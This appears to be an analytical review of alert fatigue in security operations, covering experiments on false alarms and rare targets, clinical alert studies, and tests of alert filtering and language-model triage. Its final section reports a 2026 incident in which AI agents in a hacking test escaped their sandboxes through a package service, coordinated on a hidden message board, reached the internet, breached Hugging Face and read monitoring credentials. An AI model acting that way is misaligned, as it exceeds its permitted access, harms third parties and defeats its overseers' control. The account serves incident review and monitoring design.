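The share of escalations that were correct fell by 47 percentage points, and Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate. But most of the fall would be expected from the change in the mix of alarms, even if participants judged each alarm equally well. Given 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, a participant who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would make 25 escalations, of which 80% would be correct. Given seven true alarms and 43 false ones, the same participant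 would make about 14 escalations, of which 39% would be correct. The group that received the second mix had a median of 33% and a mean of 42%, so its members may have judged individual alarms about as well as the other group. The senior analyst would still have had many more false escalations to review.

The extra time is harder to dismiss, since both groups had the same number of alarms. Participants spent an average of 15.6 seconds on each alarm in one group and 21.4 in the other. The slower group may have needed more time because they saw too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. Or false alarms may take longer to judge, because participants have to find the innocent explanation. If a true alarm took 7.5 seconds and a false one 23.7, the groups' different mixes of true and false alarms would account for the whole gap. Layman and Roden did not compare the time spent on each kind.

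The result for missed attacks is inconclusive because the difference was not statistically significant and the mean and median point in opposite directions. With only seven true alarms per person, one miss changes a participant's score by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

Roden's (2019) master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, seems to describe the same experiment with 51 participants, but gives the higher share of false alarms as 96%. Participants in that group caught nearly 100% of true alarms, compared with about 90% in the other group. The discrepancy between the two accounts is unexplained, but they would be consistent if the researchers later decided that five alarms they had labelled false were really true. This is only a guess, though it would also explain why detection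 looks worse in the 2023 paper, because participants would have dismissed some of those five as harmless.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people do badly at finding things that seldom appear. Their participants searched cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Other researchers have since found the same effect many times, including in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

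The effect may worsen as items become rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found a logarithmic relationship between an item's frequency and its detection rate, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by a similar number of percentage points. The data came from players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

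*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested how the rarity of malicious emails affects people's ability to detect them. In a simulated clerical job, participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy again fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. Each participant in the 1% condition saw only about three attacks, so their individual scores were very rough.

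Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. The filter may still be worth having. Suppose people miss 10% of attacks when 60 of 300 emails are attacks, and 40% when a filter leaves only three attacks. They miss six attacks without the filter and about one with it. The danger is greater if the filter removes the crude attacks and leaves the ones that would do the most damage.

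Layman and Roden suggest that attacks may have to be very rare before people miss more of them, since Sawyer and Hancock found their effect when 1% of emails were attacks. The visual experiments make a sharp cut-off at 1% seem unlikely, because people also miss more targets when 10% of pictures contain one than when 50% do. But finding a shape hidden in a picture is a different task from reading a few labelled fields, so the effect could begin at a different attack rate.

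### Long watches and wandering minds

The effects of rarity and tiredness are hard to separate because a long series of harmless cases is boring. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

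People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. In most of the statistical models, how common the targets were added little once the models accounted for mind wandering. This surprised Dewis and colleagues, who concluded that mind wandering explains much of the effect of rarity but probably not all of it.

Even this conclusion is tentative, because the researchers controlled how often the T appeared but could only ask about mind wandering. Something else may have caused both the wandering and the misses. Making targets rare also did not clearly increase mind wandering on screens without a target, which made up 90% of the screens in the rare-target group. The questions may have drawn people's attention back to the task, which would have made the experiment underestimate the problem.

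Older research on long watches applies only partly to alert queues. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in those experiments watched for brief signals, while a screener's image stays in place until the screener moves on. A security alert also stays in place, so an analyst whose attention lapses can look again, but people may not do so. Layman and Roden let participants return to any alarm and change their answer, and only four of the 52 did, for a total of ten alarms.

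Participants in that experiment also decided faster as the session went on, perhaps because they were learning the task or getting tired. The session lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show what happens at the end of a night shift.

### Repeated alerts in clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used medical records to study how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners responded to alerts in their daily work at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

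How often clinicians accepted reminders did not detectably depend on how many patients they saw or how many appointments they had. Each additional reminder per appointment, however, was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given reminder. At that rate, acceptance would be about two-thirds lower with three more reminders per appointment. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

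A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Clinicians rejected later reminders 88% of the time if they had rejected the first one, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. Many of those rejections were probably right, since the clinician had already considered the question. Repeats are therefore similar to benign triggers in a SOC, and a lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean worse judgement.

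Ancker and colleagues also looked for a gradual loss of interest in individual alerts. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six reminders introduced during the study. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

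This was an observational study, so it cannot prove that extra reminders caused clinicians to accept fewer. Patients with several illnesses set off more reminders and leave clinicians less time for each one, which could also explain the link. The link remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were, but the measure of illness was rough.

Later hospital research suggests that relevance and timing also affect how staff respond to alerts. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts. In some of these studies, staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

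### From students to security analysts

Layman and Roden recruited mostly computing students from one university, and Bliss and colleagues tested only undergraduates. The participants' motivation is a bigger problem than their inexperience, because many organisations have novices look at alerts first. A student with guaranteed course credit loses nothing by missing an attack, but an analyst might lose a job, and analysts who fear blame may escalate more alerts than students would.

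The experiments differ most from real monitoring in how often attacks occur. Even in Layman and Roden's harder condition, one alarm in seven was true. Roden reports that the university's monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day and flagged about 10,000 other notable events, and that only two to four of these were real incidents. At the Illinois research facility, successful attacks caused about one alert in 10,000. If detection keeps falling as attacks become rarer, the experiments understate how many attacks working analysts miss.

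Other differences could make working analysts miss fewer attacks than the experiments suggest. They know their own network, so they can more easily recognise unusual activity, and they can spend 15 minutes on a suspicious alert instead of 20 seconds. An attack may also set off many alerts, giving an analyst who misses the first more chances to catch it. The experiments show fairly reliably that distrust and rarity change people's behaviour, but their percentages are not reliable estimates of how often a SOC misses attacks.

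### Fewer alerts, more precise alerts and planted tests

A SOC can reduce the number of alerts without making them more precise, for example by watching half as many machines. The best support for doing this is Ancker and colleagues' finding that clinicians who received fewer reminders at a time accepted a larger share of them. Fewer alerts also leave more time for each one. But in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues concluded from published evidence that reducing alarms in industrial control rooms had worked less well than people expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information.

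The experiments on reliability and rarity suggest that alerts should be more precise. Layman and Roden kept the number of alarms constant and found that participants finished sooner and sent on far fewer false alarms when more of the alarms were true. They also describe an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, in which people trained on alarms that were 52% true later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on alarms that were 12% true. Both groups took the same test, so the share of true alarms in the test cannot explain the difference. Removing repeated alerts and known benign triggers makes a queue shorter and more precise.

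Automatic blocking can lower precision, the share of alerts that are real. Suppose a queue has 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real. Removing 500 false alerts raises precision from 2% to 4%. If software instead blocks 15 of the real attacks and removes their alerts, precision falls to about 0.5%, and analysts have to find the five attacks the software couldn't block.

Planting known test cases raises the share of alerts that look like real attacks, without changing the detection tool. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. The daily test events that could have exposed Equifax's broken monitor would not have this effect, because software would handle them before an analyst saw them.

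*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with students that tested whether adding extra targets helps people find rare ones. In the simplest, students looked for a T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which had a T. Mixing in 50 more screens that all had a T helped students find more of the Ts on the original 250 screens, and false alarms stayed rare.

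The benefit depended on which letters the researchers planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O but only one of them appeared in the tests, they became no better at finding the other. In the fourth experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and students' detection of it rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more common letter, which may explain the difference. The tests improved detection even when students weren't told the answer afterwards, though telling them helped.

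Earlier results are mixed. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that worked was bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, and that this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read every image. Having a second person review every alert would double a SOC's work, though.

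Planted tests would take less analyst time, but Becker and colleagues used a very large number of them. They added 50 screens with targets, which raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. A SOC with 200 alerts a day, nearly all of them false, would need about 67 tests a day to reach 25%. Ten tests a day would bring the share to just under 5% and take two and a half hours, at 15 minutes each. Nobody has shown that so few tests would improve detection.

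Ten tests a day would still help measure how often analysts miss such alerts. After a month the SOC would have 300 results, and if analysts had missed 20% of the tests, the true miss rate would probably be between 15% and 25%. The tests would have to resemble a range of real attacks, including kinds the SOC has never faced, because analysts who learned to recognise the tests could score well and still miss real attacks.

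## Tests of methods for reducing and ranking alerts

An organisation can also shorten or sort the alert queue before anyone reads it, by making detection rules more precise, grouping related alerts into one case, adding up risk scores for each machine or user, or having a language model investigate alerts and recommend verdicts. These methods clearly save time, but it is less certain how many real attacks they hide, partly because most tests use simulated attacks.

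### Making rules more precise

Suppose a rule raises an alert whenever a server sends more than 50 gigabytes to an outside address in one night. A storage server sets it off every night by sending 400 gigabytes to a backup provider. An engineer could tune the rule in four steps:

1. Find out which program sent the data and where, and ask the server's owner whether it was the backup.
2. Choose details that distinguish the backup from a theft, such as the program, the server and the provider's address.
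3. Add an exception for transfers that match all of these details.
4. Run the new rule on old logs and on a staged theft, to check that it ignores the backup and still catches the theft.

Exempting the whole server would be quicker, but a thief could then copy anything from it unnoticed. Even with the narrow exception, a thief could go unnoticed by using the backup program to send files to another account with the same provider. The exception also needs a review date, because *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that exceptions in a public rule collection were rarely removed.

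*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested tuning in a simulated company of 200 people, which its author, Jérémy Canale, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. For 12 hours, software recorded which rules went off for which users and machines during harmless activity, and it then suppressed those combinations. False alarms fell from 4,310 a day to 62, but the rules also caught about 13% fewer attacks, with the detection rate falling from 69% to 60%. The loss was much larger for kinds of attack that Canale added after tuning the rules, where tuning reduced the detection rate by two-thirds.

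### Grouping related alerts

DeepCASE, a system from 2022, groups alerts by what happened before them. Suppose a laptop raises an alert because it has connected to an unfamiliar outside address. DeepCASE handles it as follows:

1. It collects the laptop's preceding alerts, which report that someone installed a program and that the program changed the start-up settings.
2. A neural network estimates which of these earlier alerts are most relevant to the new one.
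3. The software puts the alert in a group with others that have a similar history.
4. An analyst examines the group and labels it, for example as a harmless update to video-call software. Later alerts that fit the group get the same label.

Malware may install itself and connect to the internet in much the same way, so its alert could end up in the harmless group, where no analyst would look at it.

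According to the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by 90.5% in its own evaluation, which included real company data, and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. If that error rate is a share of all alerts, and only 0.01% of alerts come from attacks, the errors could include up to a tenth of the attack alerts. The survey adds that DeepCASE has trouble starting without past data, and that attackers might disrupt its grouping by inserting events of their own.

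NoDoze, published in 2019, scores each alert by how unusual the chain of events leading to it is. An alert about a script contacting an outside server gets a low score if the company's update tool started the script, as it does every day, but a high score if an email attachment started it. NoDoze also cuts the chain down to its most unusual steps, so analysts have less to read. In its own evaluation, on invented attack scenarios, it removed more than 99% of the recorded events with a precision of 91%.

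A later test gave less favourable results for NoDoze. In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own system on recordings of staged attacks from DARPA, the US defence research agency. When each system could list only 30 steps per alert, 86% of the steps NoDoze picked belonged to the attack, but it found only 27% of the attack's steps. The 30-step limit made it likely that a system would miss many steps, and Wu and colleagues' own system found only 31%. For 11% of the real alerts, none of the 30 steps NoDoze listed were related to the attack. The test measured how well NoDoze explains an alert, not how often it would lead someone to dismiss one.

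Grouping alerts can also reveal attacks that no single tool would detect. In the simulated company, linking alerts by the people, devices and services they shared raised the detection rate for attacks spanning several systems from 62% to 81%, with the same limit of ten false alarms a day.

### Adding up risk scores

Risk-based alerting holds back minor alerts until enough of them concern the same machine or user. Suppose that a PDF reader crashes on a machine, someone creates a new user account there, and then an unusual amount of data leaves it. None of these events may justify an alert, but together they could mean that malware is stealing data. Each has a weight between 0 and 1, say 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. One version of the method, in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, updates the machine's risk after each event:

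new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

The crash brings the risk to 0.3, the new account to 0.58 and the transfer to 0.79. The last value is above the threshold of 0.7, so an analyst receives one alert about all three events. The risk halves every six hours, so an intruder who waited 12 hours between steps would bring it to only 0.56, and the analyst would receive no alert.

Splunk sells software for risk-based alerting and has helped make the method popular. At Splunk's conferences, users have reported cutting their alerts by 80%, or by a factor of 800, and raising the share of real alerts from 7% to 33%. These figures don't count attacks that the method hid.

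Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic evaluation. They work at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, and RWTH Aachen University, and their paper names no funder. Instead of choosing a threshold, they gave every alert a score and ranked them, so that analysts could start at the top and read as far as time allowed. An alert scored higher if:

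- its rule had a high severity level;
- the same machine raised many alerts at around the same time;
- the same machine raised many different kinds of alert;
- that kind of alert was rare;
- that kind of alert did not recur at regular intervals, as alerts about scheduled jobs do.

The combined score was a weighted average of these five. The researchers set the weights for each dataset using the other seven, to avoid tuning them to the data being tested. Variety, meaning many different kinds of alert, received the most weight, at 44% on average.

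The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

| Dataset and detection tool | Alerts | Attack alerts | Severity alone | Combined score | Combined score, using only earlier alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDALE, Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ERPCorp, Falco | 15,060 | 1,866 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
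| AIT-ADS, Wazuh | 23,116 | 7,661 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| AIT-ADS, Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SOCBED, Sigma | 172 | 36 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| SOCBED, Suricata | 170 | 138 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| APT29S2, Sigma | 13,861 | 13,612 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| APT29S2, Suricata | 453 | 142 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Average | | | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

ERPCorp, the company dataset, is the only one with real background activity. Customers and administrators used 44 of the company's servers as usual for about six days. Meanwhile the researchers staged an attack in which they broke into a server, installed a backdoor, copied out confidential files and ran ransomware. Ranking by severity was no better than guessing, while the combined score was almost perfect. But the attack set off 1,866 alerts, many of them in a dense cluster, so even a simple count of alerts per machine could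 pick it out.

For two datasets, the paper reports what analysts would find if they read only the top 10% of the ranking. In AIT-ADS's Suricata data, they would read about 919 of 9,186 alerts and find 43 of the 44 attack alerts, compared with about 29 if they ranked by severity. In DEDALE, they would read about 182 of 1,819 alerts and find 50 of the 51 attack alerts, compared with about eight if they ranked by severity. They would miss about 2% of the attack alerts in each dataset, but they would still see dozens of alerts about each attack.

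These results provide little evidence about how often the method would hide a whole attack, because the eight datasets contain only five attacks, three of which appear twice, recorded by different tools. The hardest case would be an attack that raises a single alert, because the two most useful parts of the score increase with the number and variety of alerts. DEDALE also had a set of 130,000 network alerts, of which only two came from the attack. Uetz and colleagues left it out because results based on two alerts would be unstable. That reason is statistically sound, but the excluded set was the one that most resembled a real alert queue.

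The ranking also works best when it can use later alerts, which means waiting 30 minutes with a one-hour window. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. The paper considers this manageable, and there was no visible loss on the company data. However, the better ranking would come too late for a theft that takes 27 minutes.

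Uetz and colleagues did not run DeepCASE on their data, so they provide no independent check of its 90.5% figure. They also did not test the ranking with analysts, who might distrust it and read the low-ranked alerts anyway.

### Having a language model investigate

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a study with European Union funding, gave language models an invented alert about a web server that read only "Suspicious behaviour". One investigation went like this:

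1. A standard search counted the server's recent events and listed the most common alerts and addresses.
2. The model read the results, chose up to four prepared searches and picked keywords to look for in the login records.
3. The software ran the searches and found 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, all from one address.
4. The model summarised the evidence.
5. In a separate step, the model gave a verdict of "malicious" with 90% confidence and recommended resetting daryl's password.

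The model could also have answered "benign" or "uncertain", or asked for one more round of searches.

The researchers ran this with four small, cheap models, 100 times each on logs from an attack and 100 times each on logs from a quiet period. Without the searches, no model classified the attack as malicious. With them, the models did so in 81% to 100% of runs and wrongly classified it as benign in 0% to 4%. GPT-5-mini classified the attack correctly every time, but it labelled every harmless run "uncertain", so it would have saved analysts no decisions. All the attack runs used the same half hour of logs, so the results show that the models were fairly consistent, but not that they would detect other attacks.

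*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested stronger models on two collections of alerts.

The 2026 paper reports that on the larger collection, where half the alerts were attacks, GPT-5 wrongly dismissed 4% of the attacks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dismissed none. On the smaller collection, each model missed one of the five attacks, but with so few attacks the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The models also had an easier task than analysts do, because each alert came with the relevant recording of network traffic.

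In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), from two American universities and Google, made the models find the evidence themselves by searching the logs surrounding the alerts. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. Five common ways of organising the investigation missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

The models often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, although they might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking a model to review its own verdict made the results worse. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

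Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the false ones. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alerts, so escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts. Nobody would know this in advance, but since such a crude method can pass the test, passing it is weak evidence of good judgement in harder cases.

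In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a language model tested in a simulated company removed 90% of the false alarms it received but wrongly dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. One likely reason is that it could close an alert when it was only 70% confident that the activity was harmless. If that confidence is accurate, a closed alert could have up to a 30% chance of being an attack. The limit in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* is far lower, at about 9%, assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

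A more cautious version of the simulated system sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only at 90% confidence. This version found 61% of attacks, with about six false alarms a day. The model made the final decision on 25 attacks and dismissed none of them, though that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks.

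Trials with people have not measured this kind of error well. Ndichu and colleagues describe a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly for help with understanding commands and writing text. The study recorded how they used the model but not whether their decisions improved. In Microsoft's 2023 trial of its own product, Security Copilot, 149 novices worked about 26% faster with the assistant and were 7% more accurate. The participants knew whether they had the assistant, and the results were not peer reviewed. The overall accuracy score also does not show how many attacks participants dismissed.

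### How realistic the test data are

Attacks made up half of the cases in Eilertsen and colleagues' experiment and 18% of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues'. In Uetz and colleagues' dataset with the fewest attack alerts, attacks still accounted for about 0.5% of alerts, roughly fifty times the share at the Illinois research facility.

The difference matters most for precision. The best system in Tsegai and colleagues' test escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, the same system would escalate nearly 120 harmless alerts for each real one. Its precision would fall from about 95% to less than 1%.

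Some of the tests also share a data source. Uetz and colleagues used the same simulated attack from the Austrian Institute of Technology as Tsegai and colleagues, and Eilertsen and colleagues used an earlier dataset in the same series. All three studies therefore depend partly on how one institute simulated a company network.

Results from real organisations are few and mixed. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues cites a filter at one company that kept 99.6% of the highly critical alerts, from work that one of them led at a Japanese public research institute. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* applied its methods to 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the methods found the activity of a team of test attackers only once. Those records came from a single source and lacked the information about users and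 devices that the methods rely on.

### When software dismisses the alert

All these methods move the decision to dismiss an alert from a tired person to a threshold or a model. If a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are true, a filter that removes 95% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones would leave 68 alerts to review and discard one true alert a day.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
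|---|---|---|
| False alerts in the queue | 980 | 49 |
| True alerts in the queue | 20 | 19 |
| Precision | 2% | 28% |
| Time to read them all, at 15 minutes each | 250 hours | 17 hours |
| True alerts removed before anyone sees them | 0 | 1 |

The filter cuts the workload by 93%, and more than a quarter of the remaining alerts are real, but analysts have no sign that any real alerts are missing. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the usual tolerance for filters in production is missing less than 2% of true alerts, and this filter would miss more.

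A lost alert matters less if the filter's mistakes are independent, because an attack that sets off many alerts can still be detected from the others. A tired analyst who misjudges one alert may recognise the next, but a filter tends to treat similar alerts alike, so it may remove every alert from the same attack. In the worst case, it hides 5% of attacks completely.

Defenders of filtering reply that the true alerts a filter removes should be compared with the ones people never open. If the SOC has time for only 100 alerts a day and picks them at random, it opens two of the 20 true alerts and leaves 18 unread. With the filter, it can open all 68 remaining alerts, including 19 true ones. Even a filter that removed half the true alerts would leave ten, five times as many as the SOC opens when it picks at random.

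In the simulated company, tuning the rules caused them to miss some attacks. But when analysts could tolerate only ten false alarms a day, the tuned rules found 52% of attacks, while the original rules found none. A filter with a fairly high error rate can therefore be much better than no filter for a badly overloaded SOC.

The argument for filtering is weaker for alerts that staff would have opened anyway. If analysts always read alerts about the company's most valuable files first, filtering those alerts saves some time but can only increase the number of missed attacks, unless the false alarms it would have removed make the analysts careless. A SOC can send alerts about those files directly to a person and filter the rest of the queue, if there are few enough unfiltered alerts to read in time.

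## Missed warnings in AI developers' own incident reports

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack another company. In the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings, which the company described in a technical report that August.

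OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could download software from a shared internal package service. The agents used this service to post messages to each other and to reach the internet.

### The warnings from May to July

| Date (2026) | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI reports none |
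| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about a port sweep | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after the package service crashes | Responders find a break-in and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI reports none |
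| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports none |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity under the package service's access rights | Staff begin stopping the test runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI does not say whether the warning in May was an automated alert or someone happened to notice the activity, and it does not say what the team did next. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a team saw such activity more than once and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell senior staff. OpenAI's account does not say that the team decided this, and the team may not have realised there was a decision to make.

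The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, in which one machine tries to connect to many others to see which will accept. The responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the package service as an improvised message board and as a route to other machines. The agents had also gained administrator access to the service the evening before the alert, but the responders apparently did not discover this until July.

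The on-call staff had a good reason to stop the run. Tracing the sweep to a test ruled out an outside intruder, but it also revealed that agents which were supposed to be isolated were talking to each other and reaching other machines. The decision to let the run continue is still understandable, because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking. The alert resembled a benign trigger, much like the scheduled scan by an organisation's own scanner that Moosmann and colleagues showed to analysts.

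Responders acted much faster on 5 July. They took the package service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer. The response treated the incident mainly as a software fault. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route.

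### Where the response failed

The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's technical report. But a team had seen agents use it in May, and responders had described it on 27 June. This is the clearest evidence of failed escalation in the case. If the leaders had known that agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests closed after the rebuild.

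On 27 June, staff investigated the alert but underestimated what they found, a misjudgement that more monitoring would not have corrected. More monitoring would have helped during the breach itself in July. OpenAI had software that read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run on these evaluations, and OpenAI mentions no alert between 5 and 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" warnings.

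OpenAI's technical report states that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, is more candid. It says the signals "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. Both note that OpenAI is judging with hindsight.

Ignoring a warning during training carries a risk that ordinary companies don't face, because the model can learn the behaviour that caused the warning. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did to complete them. OpenAI later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other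 agents, became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Stopping in late May might therefore have changed how the model behaved in July, as well as closing one route to the internet. This is uncertain because the training had other flaws, including impossible tasks.

### Whether the staff were fatigued

OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the number of alerts or the false-positive rate, so alert fatigue is possible but unproven. The responders on 27 June paid enough attention to find the source of the sweep, so it is unlikely that fatigue made them ignore the alert. But fatigue can also weaken the response to an alert that someone has read. As at Target, we don't know how many similar alerts staff had received before or how many had proved harmless. If this was the first such alert, the decision seems to stem more from a lack of clear rules about what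 a test may do.

An independent review might have settled this, but OpenAI limited what the reviewers could examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope, and the reviewers mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set these dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

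The dates cover the attack well but fall almost exactly between the alerts of 5 and 19 July. The review is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it shows almost nothing about how staff handled warnings. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the public account of the staff's decisions is OpenAI's own.

### The alert that worked

OpenAI had a chance to connect the breach to its own agents before 19 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

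The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on 19 July, eight days after the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. It concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems and at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. By 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

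The attack on OpenAI's systems moved too fast for a response that took an afternoon to protect the secrets. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read them. Staff at most companies would be pleased to contain an intrusion within an afternoon, and Capita took 58 hours to disconnect one laptop.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI announced a rule of this kind on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in several stages:

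1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step.
2. They pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of actions.
3. The system alerts staff, with a target of 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces in the monitoring.
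4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Unless those teams can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

The two half-hours can add up to an hour, plus the time the monitoring takes to detect the activity. Press accounts made the rule sound stricter than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* said that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* said that responders must pause it. OpenAI itself says teams are "expected to" pause the run, which a person still has to do. The company is working on software that would end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond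 soon.

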